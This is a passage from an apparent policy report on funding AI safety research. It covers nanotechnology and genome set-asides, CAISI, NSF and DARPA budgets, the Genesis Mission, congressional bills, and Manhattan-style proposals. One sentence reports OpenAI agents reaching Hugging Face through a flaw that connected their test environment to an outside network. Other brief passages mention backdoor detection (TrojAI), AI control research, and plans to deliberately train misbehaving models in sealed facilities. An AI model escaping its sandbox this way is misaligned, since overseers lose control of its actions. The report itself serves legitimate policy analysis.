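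The reviewers' independence also has limits. The director of the coordination office commissions the National Academies' reviews, and the office's budget pays for them. The Act lists 13 subjects for each review, including whether the programme has paid enough attention to ethical and environmental concerns, but recent reviews have each covered only a few. Agencies could evidently disregard the reviewers' advice, too. When the 2013 committee called for firmer plans for the signature initiatives, it noted that PCAST had recommended much the same the year before.

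### Quantum technology

Quantum technology uses the behaviour of individual atoms, electrons and particles of light for computing, measurement and secure communication. In the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, Congress copied much of the nanotechnology model, including the White House subcommittee, coordination office, advisory committee and annual budget report. But it was more specific about what the agencies should build.

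The Act told the NSF and the Energy Department to set up between two and five research centres each. An NSF centre could receive up to $10 million a year and an Energy Department centre up to $25 million. NIST could spend up to $80 million a year. With five centres at each agency, these limits added up to $1.275 billion over five years. The Energy Department opened five centres in 2020 and committed the full $625 million allowed. The NSF also set up five, but at $25 million each over five years, half of what the Act allowed.

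The programme's budget reports show that total federal spending on quantum research rose from about $450 million in 2019 to about $1 billion in 2022. These totals also include defence research and older projects that the Act did not authorise, so not all of the increase can be credited to the Act.

NIST also helped found the Quantum Economic Development Consortium, in which companies work out shared needs such as standards, components and trained staff. Nanotechnology had a similar arrangement for research. From 2005, a group of chip companies, NIST and the NSF jointly funded university projects and reviewed each one together at least once a year. By 2013 they had supported work at 57 universities. The companies contributed because they all needed a successor to the existing transistor and none was close to having one.

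The quantum authorisations expired in September 2023. A House committee approved a bill to renew them that November, but it never became law, and senators introduced another in January 2026. As in nanotechnology, the research continued after the authorisation expired, and the Energy Department announced a further $625 million for its centres in November 2025. The programme's advisory committee had recommended renewal and expansion in 2023, but many committee members came from the universities and companies that do quantum research, so the recommendation is weak evidence that the programme was working.

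Britain's National Quantum Technologies Programme began with £270 million of new money over five years, which the government announced in 2013. A research council, an innovation agency, the defence ministry and other public bodies ran the programme together. Its core was four "hubs", each a group of universities working with companies on one application: sensors, imaging, computing or communications. The hubs received about £120 million in the first phase and £94 million in the second, which began in 2019. In 2023 the government promised £2.5 billion for quantum technology over the following ten years, and in 2024 it chose five new hubs, costing just over £100 million, whose subjects included medical sensing and navigation. Running the programme in phases gave Britain a regular occasion to change its subjects. The American nanotechnology programme had no such occasion, and its four goals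 hardly changed for years.

### Reserving money for research on risks

Governments usually start programmes like these to develop a technology, and they can easily neglect its dangers. A set-aside is meant to prevent this by reserving a fixed share of the budget for research on the technology's risks and social effects.

The best-known example comes from the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. James Watson, who led the NIH's part, promised in 1988 to spend some of the money on ethics. The NIH and the Energy Department then devoted 3 to 5% of their annual genome budgets to ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether an insurer may see a customer's genetic tests. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for the NIH's genome centre.

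It is hard to say how much this research changed. Its supporters point to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops American health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. Researchers funded by the set-aside had studied the problem and proposed rules years earlier. But the law came 18 years after the research programme began, does not cover life insurance, and might have passed anyway. A House committee complained in 1992 that the programme had no way of turning its findings into policy.

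Nanotechnology has no such minimum. In 2003 Congress required research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, among them the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It named no percentage, but it did require the annual report to show how much the agencies spent on this research. The National Science and Technology Council now reports it under "responsible development":

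| | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (president's request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nanotechnology research | $2,248 million | $2,122 million | $1,449 million |
| Responsible development | $53.9 million | $49.1 million | $15.5 million |
| Share of the total | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The last column shows only what the White House requested, because Congress decides the final budget. The White House proposed cutting total nanotechnology funding by 32% and research on responsible development by 68%. A legal minimum of 3% of the programme's budget would have kept about $43 million for that research, almost three times the amount requested. The minimum would not protect risk research from a cut to the whole programme, but it would stop an administration from cutting risk research first.

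A minimum percentage helps only if the money goes to the right projects. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked 119 projects that agencies had listed as research on the risks of nanotechnology. It judged that 22 of them, with about 18% of the money, were mainly about something else, and many of these were meant to develop uses of nanotechnology, such as cleaning up pollution. An agency that had to reach a minimum percentage would have an even stronger reason to label projects this way.

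The National Academies mainly criticised the planning. In 2009 one of their committees faulted the government's strategy for research on environmental, health and safety risks for lacking clear goals and a means of achieving them. The agencies produced a better strategy in 2011, with research priorities and principles for choosing which materials to study first. But as the National Research Council recounts, another committee warned in 2012 that the new strategy would not succeed without changes to the institutions responsible for it. The GAO found that year that the strategy lacked "performance information", such as targets and deadlines.

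The 2013 review found the working group on health and the environment active and effective, more so than the programme's other groups, so lack of effort does not explain these failings. But the group could not direct any agency's money. The 2012 committee also saw a conflict of interest in having one programme both promote nanotechnology and investigate its dangers, and wanted authority over the risk research to be clearly separate.

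Some of the research did reach workplaces. PCAST writes that research on nanoscale particles has informed safety standards for workers and consumers, but it cites only the 2009 review of the research strategy, which is weak support. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health provides better evidence. It used toxicology studies to set recommended limits on how much of a material workers should breathe in, for very fine titanium dioxide in 2011, carbon nanotubes in 2013 and silver nanomaterials in 2021. Employers can measure the air in a factory and compare it with these limits, but they are voluntary because the institute does research and cannot make binding rules. The institute spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024, and the 2026 request would give it nothing.

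For AI, a set-aside could apply to public programmes such as the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's effort to use AI in science. Suppose a public AI programme has a budget of $5 billion a year. The genome project's percentages would give:

$5 billion × 3% = $150 million a year

$5 billion × 5% = $250 million a year

If the $5 billion has to last five years, the set-aside falls to between $30 million and $50 million a year. Announcements of large programmes often leave unclear how many years the money covers, so it is worth checking this before judging the percentage. At nanotechnology's 2025 share of 2.3%, an annual budget of $5 billion would provide about $116 million for research on risks. If agencies mislabelled the same share of the money as the GAO found in nanotechnology, a nominal $150 million would fund only $123 million of actual risk research.

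Mislabelling would be easier in AI, where an agency could fill its whole quota with RLHF research that mainly makes chatbots more useful. A law creating a set-aside would need to define what counts as safety research, and someone outside the agencies would have to review the list of projects.

### What carries over to AI safety

When the American government started its nanotechnology programme, the field was young and most of its funding was public. Companies' research spending worldwide did not overtake that of governments until 2010, according to one consultancy's estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. For its first decade, the programme was therefore coordinating some of the field's most important funders. In AI, the most important funders are companies, which no committee of agencies can coordinate. They spend $100 billion or more on developing AI each year, and three per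 cent of that would be at least $3 billion, but a set-aside in a public budget would not draw on that spending. Doing so would require a levy on the companies, such as the fee on large training runs that Trout proposes.

The American government also has less AI safety research to coordinate than it had in nanotechnology. The nanotechnology programme started with eight agencies that were already doing research, and it had $464 million in its first year. The only American public funding that the *Genealogy* lists for AI safety is $20 million from the NSF, and running an office like nanotechnology's for one year would cost 15% of that. A coordinated programme for AI safety would need new money first, and the British quantum programme is a better model for that than the American nanotechnology one.

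Participating agencies would also need their own reasons to stay. The Pentagon kept paying for nanotechnology because it wanted better electronics and materials. It has a similar reason to fund research on AI agents that stay within their orders and resist hijacking, and NIST has a similar reason to work on measurement. It is harder to name an agency whose mission would lead it to fund research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. If no agency has to fund that work, agencies will spend their money elsewhere even if a shared plan lists it as a priority.

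The budget table would be easy to copy for AI safety. The United States already has a yearly report on AI research, the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement*, which Congress's 2021 AI legislation requires. Adding a separate line for safety research, with a published list of the projects behind the total, would cost almost nothing and would settle some of the disagreement about how much the government spends on it.

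A detailed shared plan would be harder to write. The National Research Council studied how the chip industry had agreed on a common research roadmap for two decades, and listed the conditions any industry would need to do the same. These include a small set of performance measures, broad agreement on how quickly they should improve, and a willingness to share information. Chipmakers could count transistors, but AI safety has no accepted measure of how safe a model is. Agencies could still decide which of them is responsible for which problem, as they did successfully in nanomanufacturing.

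Shared laboratories would partly carry over to AI safety, in the form of public computing power for researchers who cannot afford their own. But a toxicologist can buy or make carbon nanotubes and test them without the manufacturer's permission, while an outside researcher cannot do the same with a company's newest AI model.

A set-aside is easier to fund than a separate safety programme because it grows with a budget that politicians already want to increase, but it leaves research on risks to people whose main job is to promote the technology. A separate programme avoids that conflict but is easier to cancel. Congress could combine the two by fixing the set-aside's percentage in law, as it did for the genome centre, and giving control of the money to a body that does not promote AI.

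## Federal funding of AI safety research in the United States

The United States has no dedicated programme for AI safety research. The government pays for some of it through a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, the NSF, DARPA and the Department of Energy. Each decides for itself what to fund, and nobody publishes a total.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the federal government. It belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who has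 written several bills about the centre, said it had kept "many of the same functions".

CAISI also kept the same budget, receiving $10 million in 2026 as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress as directing "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on the centre and still follow the instruction.

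Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funds at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. At $300,000 a year per expert, including overheads, that would pay for 50 experts and leave nothing for computing power.

The White House wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The extra money would pay for testing commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, for joint research on securing them, and for analysing Chinese models. The same request would reduce funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole from $844 million to $729 million, although NIST planned to protect its AI work from the cut.

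The centre's problems go beyond money. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, which Transformer attributes partly to his previous job at Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer also notes that the safety reports for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI, though companies choose which findings to publish, which weakens the comparison. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds many AI safety groups, a possible source of bias. Even so, it is hard to see how CAISI can build up a research field when it cannot publish its own results.

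Most of CAISI's work is testing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a congressional committee in January 2026 that the centre should concentrate on standards, because that is what NIST does well. In July he told the same committee that the centre needed more resources to recruit people for testing and evaluation. Neither standards work nor testing includes finding out why a model misbehaves.

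### The NSF and DARPA

The NSF's best-known AI safety programme is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, set up with the foundation Open Philanthropy. A learning-enabled system has a part that learned its behaviour from data, such as the vision system of a self-driving car. The NSF wanted ways to establish with high confidence that such a system is safe, including in conditions its designers had not foreseen. It planned to spend $20 million over 2023 and 2024, and announced a first round of $10.9 million in October 2023.

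The NSF has put its total spending on AI research at more than $700 million a year. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems therefore came to about 1.4% of it:

$10 million ÷ $700 million = 1.4%

This is well below the 3 to 5% that the genome project reserved for ethical and social questions, and a foundation provided some of the $10 million.

The NSF also funds relevant work that would be missed by adding up only the grants with "safe" in the title. In 2024 it gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers inspect the internal workings of large open models that they could not run on their own machines. Researchers can also apply for computing power from the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that the NSF has led since 2024. Congress gave the resource $30 million in 2026, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies,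 Programs*, but it serves AI research of every kind.

All of this depends on the NSF's general budget, and a $10 million programme has few defenders when billions of dollars are in dispute. The White House asked Congress to cut that budget by about 57% in 2026. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that Congress instead cut it by nearly 4%, to $8.8 billion.

DARPA has worked on the reliability of AI for longer than the other agencies. It publishes no total for AI safety, but several of its programmes fall within the subject:

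- Explainable AI, which began in 2017, looked for ways to make a system's decisions understandable to the person using it.
- Assured Autonomy studied how to show that a vehicle or aircraft with learned components will behave safely, both at the design stage and while it is running.
- Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) developed defences against inputs that someone has altered to fool a model, such as a road sign with misleading stickers, and released its testing tools to the public.
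- AI Quantified, from 2024, looks for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and cannot do.
- SABER, from 2025, is building a team to attack the AI in battlefield systems and find its weaknesses.

IARPA ran a related programme called TrojAI to detect hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model.

DARPA's programmes reflect what the Pentagon needs. Adversarial robustness has received steady attention because commanders want to know whether an enemy can fool a drone's camera. Much of the work dealt with image recognition and vehicles, and it was under way before companies began selling agents that write code and use the internet. DARPA also closes its programmes after a few years, so a field that relies on the agency has to find another sponsor each time.

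### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has a short section on interpretability, control and robustness. It concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The White House recommended three things:

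- DARPA should lead a technology programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, working with CAISI and the NSF.
- The government's next strategic plan for AI research should give these subjects priority.
- Several agencies should organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses.

The first recommendation resembles the consortium led by DARPA and the NSF that Kraprayoon had proposed six weeks earlier. It would have been the closest the United States has come to a national programme, but the plan included no budget.

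The funding that followed went mainly to measurement and testing. In the 2026 deal, Congress told NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models. Published summaries of the deal list no money for the joint programme, but DARPA's budget comes from a separate defence bill, and the agency can start a programme without Congress naming it. When NIST justified its 2027 request for CAISI, it cited the Action Plan for aims such as spreading American AI abroad and beating foreign competitors, but did not mention interpretability or control.

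In April 2026, a group of members of Congress asked for full funding of NIST's work on "interpretability, testing, security, and evaluation" (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

### The Genesis Mission

The government has put far more money into using AI in science than into AI safety research. President Trump set up the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years, according to Power Magazine's *DOE’s ‘Genesis Mission’ Enlists AI to Double U.S. Research Productivity*. The Energy Department is building a shared platform that connects its 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data with AI models and agents.

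On 22 July 2026 Kratsios announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and that it had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The 278 awards came to about $250 million, a twentieth of the $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Most went to small teams, which could receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months' work. In October the Energy Department gave another $159 million to 12 larger projects, bringing its first-year total to $434 million and 297 grants, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which takes the figures from Science News.

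Some of the $5 billion may also be diverted from other research. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that total federal science funding is due to fall in 2027.

Probably almost none of the grants concern the safety of AI itself. Press reports describe about 20 of the projects, none of which is about AI safety. The largest, at $60 million over three years, uses AI to build nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* mentions others on rare-earth elements, particle accelerators, nuclear waste and space weather. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* adds fusion, enzymes and quantum magnets. A few of the unreported projects might deal with the reliability of AI, but the department did not design the competition for that. Darío Gil,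 who leads the mission, described its subject as "AI for something — for science, for engineering" in FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*.

Safety matters to the Genesis Mission's own projects. Los Alamos is leading a project on an autonomous AI system for approving nuclear fuel, and a team led by Northeastern University is building an assistant to help tune a machine that separates rare isotopes. When members of Congress asked Gil about the dangers of agents without limits, he promised strong protection for what the department was creating, but said the most likely failure was "that we don't move fast enough", according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*.

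Setting aside even 3 per cent of the first year's $434 million in grants for safety research would provide $13 million, more than Congress gave CAISI for the whole of 2026. The department already has people who could do the work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has had a centre for AI security research since 2023, and the National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic on a classifier that identifies dangerous questions about nuclear technology.

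### Whether to coordinate the funding

Kraprayoon's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would join up these scattered efforts. Its central element is a consortium in which AI companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, publicly funded researchers would work on problems the companies encounter when deploying AI. The government could use the results for its own purposes, but the companies would keep full commercial rights to them. Agencies would sign flexible contracts that avoid much of the usual procurement procedure.

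These terms would make companies more willing to take part, but would steer the research towards problems that companies already have reason to solve. Kraprayoon says elsewhere in the memo that public money should go to the work companies neglect. Someone in government would have to defend that work against partners who control the models.

The proposed fellowship has two tracks. One would support doctoral students and recent graduates with money, computing power and time in government laboratories. The other would hire researchers for fixed terms to award small, fast grants themselves. Kraprayoon points to an earlier NSF scheme for fast grants, in which more than 10% of projects led to results described as transformative. The fellowship could begin as a pilot costing $5 million to $10 million. The Energy Department already has $20 million to start a similar programme for AI in science, a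 Genesis Mission fellowship for 100 doctoral students in 2027.

Redirecting 5 to 10% of existing AI research funds to pay for the rest would yield about $35 million to $70 million a year at the NSF. The 2026 funding deal would make this harder, because it bars agencies from moving money to create or eliminate programmes without approval from Congress. An agency could still favour safety proposals within a programme it already runs, but it would probably need that approval to start a new one.

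There is also a case for leaving the funding dispersed. Researchers disagree about which approaches to AI safety will work, and several funders with different priorities are less likely to neglect a good idea than a single committee. In a 2020 review of the literature on concentrating research money, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen found that most of the arguments favoured spreading it more widely, and that larger grants often brought no more results per dollar. Their review concerns the size of grants, though, and offers little evidence on how many agencies should award them.

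CAISI's recent history is a better argument for spreading federal safety research across institutions. The White House removed the centre's head and stopped its publications within three months. Universities with NSF grants could carry on publishing, but if all federal safety research had gone through CAISI, all of it would have been subject to the same decisions.

However, spreading funding across agencies protects a field only when each one spends a useful amount. The NSF's dedicated programme averaged $10 million a year while it was making awards, DARPA follows military needs, and the Energy Department has focused on other work. Adding a second or third serious funder would do more for diversity than keeping the present ones apart. Light coordination, such as the shared budget table that the nanotechnology agencies publish, would show what no agency was funding while leaving each free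 to choose its own projects.

### Bills in Congress

Most of the relevant bills concern CAISI, which the Commerce Department can keep or close at its discretion. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the centre in law. Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 (*AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026), and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. It would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032.

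Even if the bill passed, CAISI would still need an appropriation each year. The various sums in circulation have very different standing:

| | CAISI's funding per year | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| White House request for 2027 | $28 million | A request to Congress |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million, 2027–2032 | An authorisation, approved in committee |
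| Great American AI Act | $100 million, 2027–2029 | A discussion draft |

The bill would authorise $20 million, less than the White House has requested. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because, he said, nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer's sources give another reason, a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, in this case $20 million. Both may be true, since the rule explains the low figure and Obernolte's uncertainty is reasonable while the centre's duties are still under negotiation. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more powers.

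The $100 million figure comes from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would give CAISI a much larger role, including licensing the organisations that audit AI companies. Much of the $100 million would therefore pay for oversight. Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley have also proposed $100 million for the centre.

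The draft was split into separate bills so that it would not have to pass through as many as eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the science committee approved its share in the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Several would help safety research indirectly. One would make the National AI Research Resource permanent, another would set up a voluntary scheme for tracking flaws in AI systems, and a third would have the NSF support training people to build trustworthy AI. The package's safety rules for frontier models are in a separate regulatory bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to report incidents and submit to outside audits. Researchers would learn a good deal from the incident reports.

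Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell lead a bipartisan bill to authorise CAISI's work on voluntary standards (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026). It would also create places to test AI at the national laboratories and offer prizes for solving large technical problems (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it never became law.

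### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Obernolte had hoped to combine the pieces of his package for a vote in December. If that fails, he or someone else will have to start again under a new committee majority.

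The agenda for the new Congress is mostly about regulation. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists proposals for emergency shutdown powers, audits, liability for hacking by AI agents, and a ban on superintelligence. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

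Research money should be easier to agree on. The White House has already asked for more money for CAISI, and Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, supports increasing the $20 million. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants Congress to slow down AI development, suggests putting proper funding for CAISI into a bill the president can't easily refuse, such as the annual defence bill.

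Congress could also fund research on interpretability and control through the ordinary budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its funding bills for 2027 only on 12 November, six weeks after the financial year had begun. CAISI would probably spend any increase on more testing unless Congress instructed it otherwise. Congress could do so by directing "no less than" a stated sum to this research, the wording it used in 2026 for NIST's AI work as a whole.

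## Projects with a single mission, and whether AI safety has a suitable target

American AI safety research has no overall leader and no defined endpoint. Several writers want to give it both by running it like the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Four conditions recur in successful projects of this kind: outsiders could check whether the team had reached its goal, enough of the science already existed, one leadership could choose between competing approaches, and someone was waiting to use or buy the result. This list comes mostly from famous successes, and some forgotten failures may have met the same conditions.

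### The atomic bomb and the Moon landings

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, met all four. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and a team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, a few months after General Leslie Groves took charge. Nobody knew the best way to make the explosive material, so Groves paid for several methods at once. In 1944 his scientists found that their simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium, and within weeks they reorganised their laboratory around a harder one. A committee of agencies with separate budgets would have struggled to change course that quickly. The army wanted the weapon, and a test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 showed that the new design worked.

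In May 1961 President Kennedy set Apollo the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely before the end of the decade. The United States then had 15 minutes' experience of human spaceflight. But engineers understood rockets and orbits well enough to list what they still had to learn, such as how to join two spacecraft in orbit, and NASA practised these skills on flights before the landing. In July 1969 anyone with a television could see that Apollo had succeeded.

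The US government funded the Apollo programme to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and its support faded once it had done so. NASA cancelled the last three landings it had planned, and the final crew came home in December 1972. AI safety work could not end with a single achievement, because companies keep replacing their models and each new one needs checking.

### The Human Genome Project and its private rival

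When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, Congress heard that it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. It finished in April 2003 and cost $2.7 billion, according to NHGRI, the institute that led the American part of the work. American spending rose gradually, from $87 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003, according to budget figures from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Gradual growth leaves time to train new people, which would limit the kind of pay rises Goolsbee found in the defence build-up.

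The leaders of the Human Genome Project had to decide what counted as a finished sequence. They allowed at most one error in 10,000 letters of DNA, a standard another laboratory could check by sequencing the same stretch again. The final sequence covered a little over 90% of the genome, which NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* describes as close to the limit of the technology at the time. Other scientists filled in most of the rest by 2022. The leaders had picked a reachable target, and the sequence was useful long before it was complete.

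The Human Genome Project had looser leadership than Apollo. At least 20 institutions in six countries took part, with no single person in command. Shared rules provided some of the coordination. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the project's scientists agreed to put every assembled stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 letters into a public database, preferably within 24 hours. Each laboratory could then see what the others had done without waiting for them to publish.

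In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter became head of a new company, Celera, which set out to sequence the human genome before the public project, using a faster method. Celera could use the public data but restricted access to its own. The public project responded by bringing its deadline forward by two years, and the two sides announced their draft sequences together in June 2000. The race probably got the genome to scientists sooner.

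However, Celera's ownership claims held back later research. Celera used contracts rather than gene patents to stop customers from passing the data on, and charged for licences to use it commercially (Written Description, *Heidi Williams*, 2011). The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, which took two years at most. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30%, and that the effect persisted after the genes became public. Celera's genes might have been less promising to begin with, but the result held up under several methods of comparison.

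Williams compares what happened to Celera's genes with what would have happened had they always been public. Her study does not show that science would have been better off without Celera, since some genes might then have taken longer to sequence. In later work with Bhaven Sampat, she found no comparable effect from gene patents. One possible reason is that a patent application makes the invention public, while Celera's contracts limited who could see the data. AI companies' control over their models looks more like Celera's contracts than like patents, except that no public project is on course to reproduce the newest models within two years.

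### Vaccines and a simulated brain

Companies also owned the products in Operation Warp Speed, the American government's COVID-19 vaccine programme of 2020. The government backed six vaccines that used several techniques, and paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. Pfizer took no federal money for development but agreed to sell 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if regulators authorised its vaccine. Scientists had already spent years working on vaccines against related viruses. A former drug company executive and an army general led the programme together, which suggests a project can work with two leaders if they divide the work clearly.

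The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced beforehand that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective. In Pfizer's main trial, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, compared with 8 who received the vaccine. The FDA authorised two vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Deliveries fell well short of the original hope of 300 million doses by January 2021.

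An AI safety programme could copy much of this, including backing several approaches, paying for results, and having an outside regulator set the standard in advance. But the regulator would need to know what counts as success. This was fairly simple for a vaccine, because vaccinated people should fall ill less often than unvaccinated people.

Europe's Human Brain Project lacked a goal that its field accepted. The European Commission launched it in 2013 as a ten-year project expected to cost about €1 billion. Its founder, Henry Markram, wanted to simulate the whole human brain on a computer. Many neuroscientists thought this was premature, and it was unclear what a simulation would explain or how anyone would recognise a good one. In July 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter threatening a boycott, partly because the leadership had dropped much of the planned research on cognition.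 After mediation, the project replaced its small executive board and shifted towards shared tools and data.

The project cost about €600 million and ended in 2023. It produced detailed brain atlases and a computing platform for other researchers, but no simulated human brain. Its money, strong leader and ten-year horizon did not make up for the dispute over its goal.

### Proposals for AI

People who call for a Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme for AI may want to make AI safe, or to build powerful AI before anyone else does. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* objects that the atomic bomb led to an arms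 race, and that President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

A race can also continue after the reason for starting it has gone. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would build one first. Germany decided against a full-scale effort in 1942, but the Americans did not know that, and they carried on even after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

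Salon's *Why we need a “Manhattan Project” for A.I. safety*, a 2023 commentary by a sociologist, proposes a "San Francisco Project", an international effort larger than the Manhattan Project to solve the technical problem of building safe AI. It could be a single isolated facility, a set of large grants to university laboratories, or a series of prizes, perhaps including $1 billion for a complete solution to alignment. The sociologist insists that the project must stay focused on safety, or it would help to make AI more dangerous. To award the $1 billion prize, judges would have to recognise a complete solution, and nobody has worked out how they could.

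Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) mixes the two purposes. He suggests that the government compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to share their plans in confidence and work together on safety. Most commercial work would continue as before. Companies developing models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, then the best model, would have to accept outside audits and keep their weights secret. The riskiest training runs could take place only in government data centres disconnected from outside networks. At other government centres, academics could study the internal workings of large models.

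Hammond also wants the government to build models far more powerful than companies can afford, including some that may be dangerous. He argues that this is the only way to learn what future models can do years before companies can sell them. Researchers would deliberately train some models to misbehave, which he considers too risky for a private company. If a model turned out to be uncontrollable, he would rather researchers discovered this in a sealed facility, and the discovery would also provide firm grounds for stopping. The project might create the danger it was meant to study, but Hammond accepts that risk because he expects AGI to arrive whatever the government does.

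Events since then have strengthened his argument for isolation. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through an unknown flaw in software that connected their test environment to an outside network, a connection that a true air gap would not have. His argument about the budget has become weaker. In 2023 he compared the Manhattan Project's $24 billion, in today's money, with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, so the government could have spent 120 times as much as that training run cost. Chessen and Martell (2025) write in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027. If the cost came near that, $24 billion would not be enough for the government to outspend a single training run.

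Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, think an AGI project should be modelled on Apollo, which was civilian and largely public, rather than on the Manhattan Project. They argue that a secret military programme would make the public suspicious and could provoke a race with China. They estimate that each of the two projects cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today, although spending reached that share only in the most expensive years. A politician who promises "a Manhattan Project" could therefore mean $24 billion in total or $100 billion a year.

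Safety and security research is only one of Chessen and Martell's seven aims. The others include spreading AI through the economy, collecting data and building power stations. They want AGI to be trustworthy, but the programme would exist mainly to develop and use it. Apollo was manageable because it had a clear end point, which seven broad aims lack. Apollo was also still a race despite its openness, as the Soviet Union was trying to reach the Moon too. Still, their argument for working in public applies strongly to safety research, because companies need to be allowed to read findings in order to adopt them.

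*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) asks how the government could build AGI less dangerously, without taking a position on whether it should. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block the training of a new model. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a channel required to resolve them, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. The leaders would keep the option of giving up the race if the evidence showed that they could not win it safely. The Manhattan Project's history suggests that they would find this hard.

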